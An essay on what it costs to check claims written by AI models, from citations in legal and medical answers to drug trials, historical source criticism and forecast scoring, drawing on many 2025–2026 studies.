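Removing a false quotation doesn't necessarily remove the false claim. In January 2026, the defendants in Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, complained that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with AI without verifying its citations, and filed a correction. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

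### References in medical answers

Some chatbots invent medical references far more often than others. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that GPT invented 27% of its references on the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions, and Grok invented 50%. *Trust, truth and transparency* compared surgical information from nine AI models and found that Grok 3 invented 34% of its references, while five other models, including Grok 4, invented none.

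Web search seems to have changed the kind of citation errors models make more than it has reduced their number. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search turned on. The reviews contained 8,050 references. Problems appeared in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of these errors were entirely invented references, which is fewer than one in 500 of all references.

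In 77% of the errors, the reference had a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article. A wrong number doesn't show that a model cited a real paper for a claim the paper never made, though Yesil Science presents the errors that way. The correct article may exist and support the claim. A wrong number still wastes the time of a reader who follows it and can mislead someone who checks only that the link works.

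A real source with correct details can also be irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026) reports an audit of AI systems that write research surveys. One of them, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields.

AI models invent sources less often than they cite real ones that don't fully support their claims. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites earlier findings that sources fully supported only 51.5% of the cited statements from AI search engines, and that up to 90% of models' medical answers lacked full support. The second figure sounds worse partly because it counts whole answers rather than individual statements. If each statement independently has an 80% chance of being supported, an answer with ten statements has only an 11% chance of being fully supported.

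People make these errors too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review of the medical literature, which found that about 25.4% of citations misreported their source in some way and 11.9% did so seriously. At those rates, a person's report with 40 references would have about ten errors, five of them serious. Error rates in the reviewed studies ranged from 6.7% to more than 80%, so the average is only a rough guide, but it is still a fairer standard for AI-written reports than perfection.

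### Can a program judge support?

Some misreadings are easy to detect, such as a report that gives 50% when its source gives 30%. Others depend on the scope of a claim. Liu and colleagues give the example of a finding about Twitter that a later paper applies to all social media. The finding may be right about Twitter, but the evidence doesn't cover other sites.

One test gave eight language models 1,453 citations, some correct and others wrong in one of nine ways. The models had most trouble with errors that require understanding the passage, such as claims that are too broad. Letting the models reason before answering raised their average score by 13 points when they had to name the type of error, but by only 1.4 points when they had to decide whether the citation was correct. Each model received the relevant passage, but a reader usually has to find it in a long paper and may have to pay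 for access first.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automated checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations the checkers judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also disagreed about which citations were unsupported, with pairs of checkers scoring between 0.27 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 (no flagged citations in common) to 1 (exactly the same citations flagged).

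Much of the difference came from how strict the checkers were. On 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones, so a person using it would have had to reread most of the good citations.

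Goo and colleagues suggest using examples that people have already judged to set how strict a checker is. Suppose people have found 99 unsupported citations, and the checker scores each one for how well the passage seems to support the claim. The checker then flags every new citation whose score is no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99. If a new citation is unsupported, its score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places lead to a flag, so the checker has at least a 90% chance of catching it. This works only if the new citations resemble the old ones, and the method doesn't limit how many good citations the checker flags by mistake.

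Newer checkers may do much better. In the cardiology study, an automated checker found 60 of 62 faulty references in a sample of 270 and wrongly flagged about three good ones. But if the sample resembled the rest of the references, most of the faults in it were wrong PubMed numbers, which are much easier to confirm than a misreading of the evidence.

### The price of a search

Checking a published fact that has no citation means finding the evidence as well as reading it. VEX-Bench (Huang et al., September 2026) compared 5,880 generated articles. An AI agent's checks cost 3.6 to 169 times as much as the writing, and web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost.

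Each search cost 2.5 cents, even if it returned nothing, so the average search fee of 11.46 cents per article paid for between four and five searches. The other 6.4 cents paid for the language model that read the results. That was more than four times the average cost of writing an article, so checking would have cost more than writing even if the searches had been free.

All the articles were deliberately false or misleading, so the comparison is closer to refuting false claims, as in Brandolini's law, than to confirming an honest report. The agent's costs are estimates based on transcript length and list prices, and the total includes no time for human fact-checkers. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the average cost of 17.86 cents would buy about 21 seconds of a person's work.

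### When finding the source doesn't settle the claim

Suppose a report states that 10,000 schools use a company's software, and cites the company's website. A reader can find the page in a minute and confirm that it gives that number. But the number may be out of date, or it may include schools that tried the software once and never returned. The company's records could settle the question, but the public can't see them. News articles that repeat the number add no evidence if they took it from the same page.

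A source may also have been right, or seemed right, when it was written, but have since been overturned or retracted. Lawyers use databases called citators to find out whether a case still stands. Hicks reports that the established ones require paid subscriptions, though the Free Law Project is building a free one. For scientific papers, *AI misuse of retracted literature* examines how chatbots use retracted research on stem cells. A program can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, but a paper that hasn't been retracted can still be wrong. To check for that, a reader has to judge the methods and compare the results with other evidence.

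Repeated citation can make an invented source look real. When a title was missing from their main database, Zhao and colleagues accepted it if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This sensibly avoids rejecting obscure but genuine work, but an invented title would also pass if enough authors had copied it from one another.

Many facts have no published source, such as what two executives agreed in a private meeting, or the result of an experiment that a laboratory never wrote up. A search for such a fact may find nothing whether the claim is true or false, so a careful checker needs a third verdict, "insufficient public evidence", besides "supported" and "contradicted". More searching raises the cost of the check without changing that verdict. To settle the claim, the checker has to find someone who knows and is willing to talk, or get access to private records, and then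 decide whether to believe them.

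## Why do many medical claims have no cheap check?

Suppose a model reads a patient's file and writes that the patient takes 500 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day; that the national guideline recommends metformin as an early treatment; that an underactive thyroid is causing the patient's tiredness; and that a new drug would lower the patient's risk of a heart attack. The model writes all four claims in a moment, but some take far longer to check than others.

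| Claim | What would check it | Staff time | What stays unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's dose | The patient's record | 2.4 minutes | Whether the record is right |
| The guideline's advice | The current guideline | 15 minutes | Whether the advice is right, or suits this patient |
| The diagnosis | A further test, or the course of the illness | 3 hours | Other possible causes; some illnesses have no decisive test |
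| The effect of the new drug | A controlled trial | 64,000 hours | Effects on other kinds of patient and over longer periods |

Only the 2.4 minutes for looking at the record was measured. The other times are illustrative assumptions, including ten hours of staff time for each of the trial's 6,400 patients. At that rate, the trial takes about 1.6 million times as much time as looking at the record. At one hour per patient, it would still take 160,000 times as much.

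Looking up a guideline is as quick as checking any other citation, but only because researchers have already run the slow trials it summarises. A claim about a new drug has no earlier trials to draw on, so it can't be checked against a guideline.

### Comparing a statement with the record

In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians compared 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients with the patients' clinical notes. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. One AI-written summary in the paper breaks down into 30 claims, so checking them all at that pace would take about 72 minutes.

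The three clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time on short claims taken from AI-written summaries, but 34% of the time on claims that at least one marked "Not Supported". Some drop was inevitable, because the second group leaves out every claim that all three accepted. But 34% is close to the one-third agreement that results when one person always disagrees with the other two and only one of the three pairs agrees, so the clinicians seldom all agreed that a claim was wrong.

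Chung and colleagues also built a program to do the checking, and at its best it matched the clinicians' final verdicts on 92.7% of sentences from AI-written summaries. In one case it flagged a statement that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed they had done so for a procedure. The program can't detect omissions, and it treats the record as the truth, although medical records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text copied from older notes.

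### What clinicians miss

Clinicians who use AI drafts spend far less than 72 minutes on each one. The review *For the record*, which covers AI tools that listen to appointments and write the notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. A clinician who was at the appointment remembers much of it and doesn't have to look up every claim, so 4.5 minutes may be enough for many notes.

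A quick read may not be enough to catch errors in advice to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Four faulty drafts are too few to give a precise miss rate for everyday practice, but each was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, so the result doesn't depend on a single hard case.

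Omissions are especially hard to spot because nothing in the text looks wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information was the main problem with AI summaries in one group of hospitals. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a well-written discharge summary that listed a patient's new medicines but left out the reason for an unusual combination of painkillers and whether the patient had had a seizure. The next doctor would have had to go back to the original records to recover the reasoning.

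A wrong reason can be just as hard to notice. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that said doctors had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the patient's condition was getting worse. A clinician who read the full record found that the doctors had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet. The dose had gone up, so a reader who checked only the dose would have found nothing wrong.

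AI-drafted replies to patients save clinicians less time than the speed of drafting suggests. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per reply, and the work of reviewing drafts may cancel it out. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports a similar concern from an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations.

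Clinicians' impressions are a poor guide to how much time AI saves them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, AI summaries of patient records did not save physicians a statistically significant amount of time, but 87.5% of them thought the tool would make them faster. The researchers suggest that their test, a questionnaire about each record, underestimated the benefit in a busy hospital, where doctors return to the same record many times. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same mismatch in studies of AI-drafted replies, where measured time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt less burdened.

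Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an AI system at Google that interviewed actors playing patients in 60 text consultations, then drafted a diagnosis and a plan. A physician with at least five years' experience reviewed each draft before anything went to the patient. The review took about 60% as long as physicians had needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier study, so having the AI do the interview and the writing saved only about 40% of the physician's time.

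Independent raters also judged that the physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The AI's leading diagnosis was already right in 81.7% of cases, so the physicians had limited room to improve it, and they were new to this way of working. Still, *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of regulators' documents on AI note-taking, found that regulators treat this kind of review by clinicians as the central safeguard against error.

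### When the checkers disagree

Vedadi and colleagues could score the diagnoses because each actor's script specified the illness. Researchers have no such script for real patients, so they often ask physicians to grade a model's answers.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades that 186 physicians gave to answers in OpenAI's HealthBench test. Each grade recorded whether an answer met a stated criterion, such as recommending emergency care when the patient needed it. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all the grades were passes, two graders who passed answers at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians therefore did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

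Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so replacing the strictest or most lenient graders would hardly help. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer test questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably only slightly, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 grading decisions, found that disputes often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

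Physicians also disagree about diagnoses when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reached 75.3% agreement on breast biopsies, but 48% on borderline cases with abnormal cells. For major depression, clinicians' agreement scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No blood test or scan can settle whether someone has depression, so the usual way to check a diagnosis is to ask another clinician.

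With some diagnoses, it becomes clear over time whether the doctor was right. For example, a tumour that one doctor dismissed may keep growing until it is obvious. But treatment can make it harder to tell. If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a suspected bacterial infection and the patient recovers, often nobody finds out whether the antibiotic worked or the patient had a virus that went away by itself.

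### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 10% of people with some condition have a heart attack within five years, and a model generates the claim that a new drug would reduce this to 8%. To test the claim, researchers randomly assign patients to two groups and give the drug to only one. If the claim is true and each group has 100 patients, they should expect ten heart attacks without the drug and eight with it. But chance typically shifts the difference by about four heart attacks in either direction, so a useful drug could easily look harmful.

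Larger arms reduce the influence of chance. With *n* patients in each arm and event rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the typical chance variation in the difference, called the standard error, is the square root of [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists, which means the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all trials would miss it, because chance pushes the result down as often as up. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for *n* gives:

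*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,207

The trial therefore needs about 3,200 patients in each arm, or 6,400 altogether. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives almost the same number.

The size of the effect matters most, because the sample-size formula squares it. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives an example in which detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes 433 patients per arm. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500. Trials also have to recruit extra patients to allow for dropouts. If a tenth drop out, a trial needs to recruit about 3,560 per arm to finish with 3,200.

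Hickey and colleagues describe a real trial on this scale, which began in 2004 and compared two kinds of heart bypass surgery. Its designers expected the newer operation to reduce deaths within ten years from 25% to 20%, and calculated that they needed 2,928 patients for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They enrolled 3,102, but 16.4% of the patients assigned to the newer operation didn't receive it, which made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

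Even a well-run trial can give the wrong answer. At 80% power, one in five trials of a drug that works will miss the effect. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, notes that statistics alone can't distinguish such a miss from a drug that does nothing. A model could propose a hundred drugs in a minute, but testing them all this way would take about 640,000 patients. If ten of the drugs worked, the trials would detect about eight of them, and about two of the 90 useless drugs would also appear to work.

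### One patient's recovery

Suppose one person takes the new drug and goes five years without a heart attack. This would happen 92% of the time if the drug works as claimed and 90% of the time if it does nothing. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now raise the chance that the drug works from 50% to 0.92/(0.92 + 0.90), or about 50.5%.

In practice, a story about one recovery may be even weaker evidence. People often start a treatment when they feel worst, and many would have improved without it. Those who recover are also more likely than those who don't to recommend the treatment.

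Doctors can test a treatment on far fewer patients when almost none would recover without it. In 1922, they didn't need thousands of patients to see that insulin helped children who were dying of diabetes. If one patient in a thousand recovers untreated and half recover with a drug, a single recovery is 500 times as likely if the drug works, but few new treatments have effects that large.

### Rentosertib

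Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified the protein at the end of 2019. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company has developed candidate drugs from scratch in as little as nine to 18 months, but that after this point "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

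Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9, 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in Phase 3, the large trial that normally comes before approval. That was nearly seven years after the company identified the protein. On the company's schedule, approval would come about four years later.

Each of the 320 patients will take part for only 52 weeks, so most of the delay has other causes. Proffitt reports that the company plans to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have results by December 2029 and get approval by September 2030. On that schedule, finding the patients takes more than two years. With about 50 hospitals and clinics taking part, each has to enrol only one patient every four months, but the disease is rare and not every patient qualifies.

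A better model could speed up the search for a candidate and perhaps help hospitals find suitable patients sooner, but it can't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment. If the company keeps to its schedule, approval will come nearly 11 years after the choice of the protein, and even then doctors will have little evidence about patients who take the drug for a decade.

### Surrogate outcomes

Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring a surrogate outcome, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and should predict it. Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks, and blood cholesterol is a surrogate for heart attacks.

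Using a surrogate can make a trial much smaller and shorter. Hickey and colleagues imagine a trial of whether watermelon extract lowers blood pressure by 7 points, when patients' readings typically vary by about 10. It would need only 33 or 34 patients per arm and six weeks. The heart attack trial above needs nearly a hundred times as many patients and five years, partly because most of its patients never have a heart attack, whereas every patient's blood pressure provides information.

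A drug can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL ("good") cholesterol by about 72% and lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by about 25%. On those blood tests it looked like an excellent heart drug. Pfizer then tested it in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease, and stopped the trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug. The final count was 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without it. The drug also raised blood pressure and affected the body's hormones, which may explain some of the harm. The cholesterol results were accurate, but they didn't measure the drug's other effects.

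A surrogate is more reliable when several earlier drugs of the same type have improved both the surrogate and patients' health. Statins, a common group of heart drugs, have improved both LDL cholesterol and patients' health, but torcetrapib worked in a different way.

The early evidence for rentosertib also rests on a surrogate. In a smaller trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, according to Insilico Medicine. Lung capacity is a sensible measure because the disease steadily reduces it, and a gain is encouraging. But 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. Results from existing treatments can't show this either, because rentosertib blocks a protein they don't target.

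## How can claims about the past or about strategy be checked at all?

A drug trial may take years, but researchers can decide who gets the drug and compare the results. Nobody can rerun 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo, or have a company both enter a market and stay out of it. Historians depend on whatever evidence has survived to check a claim about the past. People who follow strategic advice can see what happens next, but not what would have happened if they had ignored it.

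### Source criticism

Suppose a model writes that a cotton mill owner cut wages in 1842 because cloth prices had fallen. A historian finds three documents that agree: a letter from the owner to the workers, a newspaper report from the following week, and a weaver's memoir from 40 years later. The historian then applies source criticism, which means asking who wrote each document, when, what the writer stood to gain, and whether the writers got their information independently.

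The owner knew the real reason but had an interest in blaming the market. The newspaper may have copied the owner's letter. The weaver had no reason to protect the owner, but may have misremembered, or learned the reason from the newspaper. The mill's account books would be better evidence, because the owner had less reason to distort private records. They could show that prices and wages both fell, but not that one caused the other.

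Independence matters because a copied error looks like agreement. If each witness has a 20% chance of getting a date wrong, the chance that three independent witnesses all get it wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them copied the first, the chance that all three are wrong is still 20%.

Historians also have to consider forgery, which language models have made easier. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), two experts tried to identify AI-written passages in a Victorian style. One accepted 40% of them as authentic, including a passage they called "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian." That passage contained stray asterisks, probably imitating the marks that scanning software leaves in old texts. The other expert caught every AI passage. Two experts are too few to give a typical error rate, but the result is a reason to ask where a document came from and who has kept it since, even if it sounds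 authentic.

### What a trip to the archive costs

If somebody has scanned the mill's account books and made them searchable, checking the wage cut might take an hour. If the books are in a box in a county record office, the historian has to travel there, find the right volume and read the handwriting. That could take days, and the historian can't know beforehand whether the answer is there. Some records no longer exist. In 1922, an explosion and fire at the Public Record Office in Dublin destroyed most of Ireland's census returns for 1821 to 1851, so nobody can now check the 1841 returns for most Irish houses.

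AI can reduce some of this work. *HistoRAG* (2026) suggests automating tasks with clear standards of correctness, such as transcribing standard forms or finding duplicate documents, and leaving historians to decide which sources matter and what they mean. If an agent decides what to search for and which results to use, the historian can't see what it passed over and may have to repeat the search to check its conclusion.

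*AI Historian* (2026) describes a system that extracts dates and events from historical texts and links each one to its source, so that a historian can read the passage. This saves time when the text is online, but someone still has to visit the archive if the document hasn't been scanned.

### Cleland and Turner on traces of the past

The philosopher Carol Cleland argues that claims about the past can be tested as well as claims in experimental science. Her example in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001) is a volcanic eruption, which leaves ash, pumice and great masses of rock. A geologist needs only a small part of this material to infer that the eruption happened, and many different parts would do. Predicting an eruption is much harder because eruptions depend on many conditions, some of them unknown.

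Crime has the same asymmetry. To hide a shooting, the killer would have to remove every fingerprint, footprint and particle of skin separately, but could have prevented all those traces by not firing the gun. The philosopher David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination, meaning that an event usually leaves far more evidence than anyone needs to infer it.

Cleland explains that scientists who study the past compare several explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a piece of evidence that one of them explains much better than the others. Before 1980, explanations for the extinction of the dinosaurs included disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite. Researchers then found large deposits of iridium in rock from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare at the Earth's surface but common in meteorites and deep inside the Earth, so either a meteorite or a volcano could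 have left it there. Researchers settled on an impact after they also found shocked quartz, because no known volcanic process could have produced so much of it. They still had to show that the dinosaurs had died out fairly quickly at around the time of the impact.

Derek Turner, another philosopher, was more pessimistic, because natural processes also destroy evidence. If you drop a ball from anywhere on the rim of a bowl, it ends up at the bottom, so you can't tell from its final position where it started. In 2005 Turner used the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something scientists would probably never know. Within a few years, researchers found that fossil feathers preserve melanosomes, tiny structures whose shape is related to colour in living birds. In 2010, one team concluded that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

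Turner (2015) concedes in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* that he lost the bet, but he doesn't accept that this supports general optimism. Scientists may never learn the colour of dinosaur skin, which seldom fossilises, and they still disagree about some feathers. One study of melanosomes found that the early bird *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, but a later chemical analysis found lighter feathers with black edges and tips. Turner now thinks that how much evidence survives is an empirical question, which philosophers can't settle with a general argument either way.

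Turner's later view is more useful for checking a model's claim. Cleland's argument explains why a little evidence can be enough, but it doesn't show which events have left any. Her examples also come from natural science, and people don't tamper with volcanic ash as they do with historical records. They burn letters, forge contracts and leave the real reason for a decision out of the minutes. An event like a wage cut, which affected hundreds of people, probably left many traces, but the owner's motive for it may have left none.

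A claim about the past can also predict evidence that nobody has found yet. Cleland describes how physicists at Princeton worked out that the big bang would have left faint radiation throughout the universe, which other researchers then detected. A historian could likewise ask a model to predict what an unscanned account book will show, then open the book to check. The model can't have memorised a book that was never online, so a detailed and correct prediction would be good evidence for the model's account of the past.

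### How models do on history questions

In 2024, models were poor at specialist history. *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser et al., 2024) tested seven models on whether past societies had particular characteristics. The models chose from four answers (present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent). The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

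Newer models do far better on school history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history papers from Poland's school-leaving exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. The exam papers and official answers were online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Some of the remaining mistakes were failures of source criticism. On one question about chronological order, six of the eight models compared what the sources described, when they should have considered who wrote them and in what context.

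A high mark can reveal little about an essay's argument. Some topics required candidates to argue against a thesis, but GPT-5.4 failed to do so two-thirds of the time. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right one. The marking scheme, written for teenagers, rewarded fluent, well-informed essays almost regardless of which side they argued.

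Professional research is harder. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about imperial China's civil service exams. With standard prompts, the best model scored about 28 out of 100 on the core tasks. The models were worst at reconciling conflicting accounts, where most met between 2% and 12% of the historians' criteria. Most of the models tested were from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may score much higher.

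Letting models search for documents helped less than prompting them to answer as professionals. Gao and colleagues blame a severe shortage of good ancient sources in the collections the models could search. Historians who could consult reference works did far better than the models at defining terms and stating facts, though the best models were competitive at historical reasoning.

The test took a lot of expert work to build. Six historians wrote the questions and reference answers from 125 works, and at least one other historian reviewed each question. Together they produced 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. They discarded questions that were too contested to mark consistently, so the scores don't cover the historical claims that are hardest to check.

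### Forecasts and advice

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. One way to find out who is right is to ask for forecasts precise enough to check against events.

Advice is harder to check than a forecast because a company sees the result of only the choice it makes. "A competitor will open a shop in Leeds by June" is a forecast, and in June anyone can see whether it was right. "You should open a shop in Leeds before the competitor does" is advice. If the company follows it and the new shop loses money, the advice may still have been good, because staying out might have cost the company even more. If the shop makes money, the company might have earned more by opening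 in York.

A conditional forecast, such as "if we open in Leeds, profits will rise", can be accurate and still mislead someone who uses it to make a decision. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from American politics. Suppose someone correctly forecasts that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A bad economy in 2026 might help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027, even if their victory did no harm. A voter who took the forecast as a reason to vote against them would then be making a mistake.

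One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but practical for an AI model. At least one company already tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study how claims about the past or about strategy can be checked. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can see what would have happened otherwise. Real politics and business are harder to predict than a game, so good results in *Freeciv* would be only indirect evidence about them. In the institute's earlier test, about a year before Alexander's November 2026 post, models were significantly worse at conditional forecasts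 than at ordinary ones.

Organisations can sometimes run their own experiments. A chain with 200 shops could try a new price in 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare sales. A company deciding whether to merge with its largest rival can't do this.

### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast of 70% is hard to judge, because the event should fail to happen 30% of the time. Researchers therefore average a score over many forecasts, most often the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For an event given probability *q*, the score is (1 − *q*)² if the event happened and *q*² if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

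Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the competitor will open a shop in Leeds by June. If the shop opens in time, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they really believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and gives that figure can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would raise the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and so would retreating to 50%. In general, if the true probability is *p*, the expected score is:

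(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the penalty for giving the wrong probability, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. The second part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so the forecaster can't reduce it.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. But a score below 0.25 doesn't necessarily show skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low score alone doesn't show how much a model has worked out about each question. If only 5% of the events in a test happen, a forecaster who always answers 5% scores 0.0475 without reading any of the questions. Comparisons between forecasters are therefore most reliable when everyone answers the same questions.

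### How many forecasts does it take?

Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions that a guesser would get right half the time. How many answers would it take to tell whether the forecaster is right 60% of the time or is guessing?

As in a drug trial, chance can hide a real difference. After *n* questions, the guesser's share of right answers typically varies by 0.5/√*n*. For the 60% forecaster, the figure is √(0.6 × 0.4)/√*n*, or about 0.49/√*n*. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real skill, the gap of 0.1 between the two has to satisfy:

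0.1 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)/√*n*

This gives *n* ≈ 194, and the forecaster would pass by getting at least 111 right. A forecaster who was right 70% of the time would need about 47 questions, and one who was right 55% of the time would need about 780.

Few organisations make that many comparable strategic decisions. A company that buys two others a year would take 97 years to reach 194, by which time the model, the company and the market would have changed. Even the US Federal Reserve, which has eight scheduled meetings a year to set interest rates, would take 24 years. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If 20 of the outcomes depend on whether one war breaks out, they provide little more evidence than a single outcome would.

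The company could instead ask a model 194 questions whose answers will be known within weeks, such as whether sales in each region will rise next month. This would be a surrogate check, a test of something easier to observe than the claim itself. A model that did well would have shown skill at forecasting monthly sales, but that skill might not extend to choosing which companies to buy.

### AI models against skilled forecasters

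On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems, including entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

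The forecasting website Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. It gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of the ten best AI bots, and hides the Pros' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores below. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the Pros win by more than chance would explain? |
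|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would arise by chance about 94% of the time. The best individual people may still be ahead of the bots, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

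These results also show that a close comparison needs many questions. In spring 2026 the teams shared 99 questions, and Metaculus put the bots' true score somewhere between −4.87 and 2.37, so the bots could have been clearly worse than the Pros or slightly better. With that much variation, it would take about 830 questions to distinguish a 1.25-point gap from chance.

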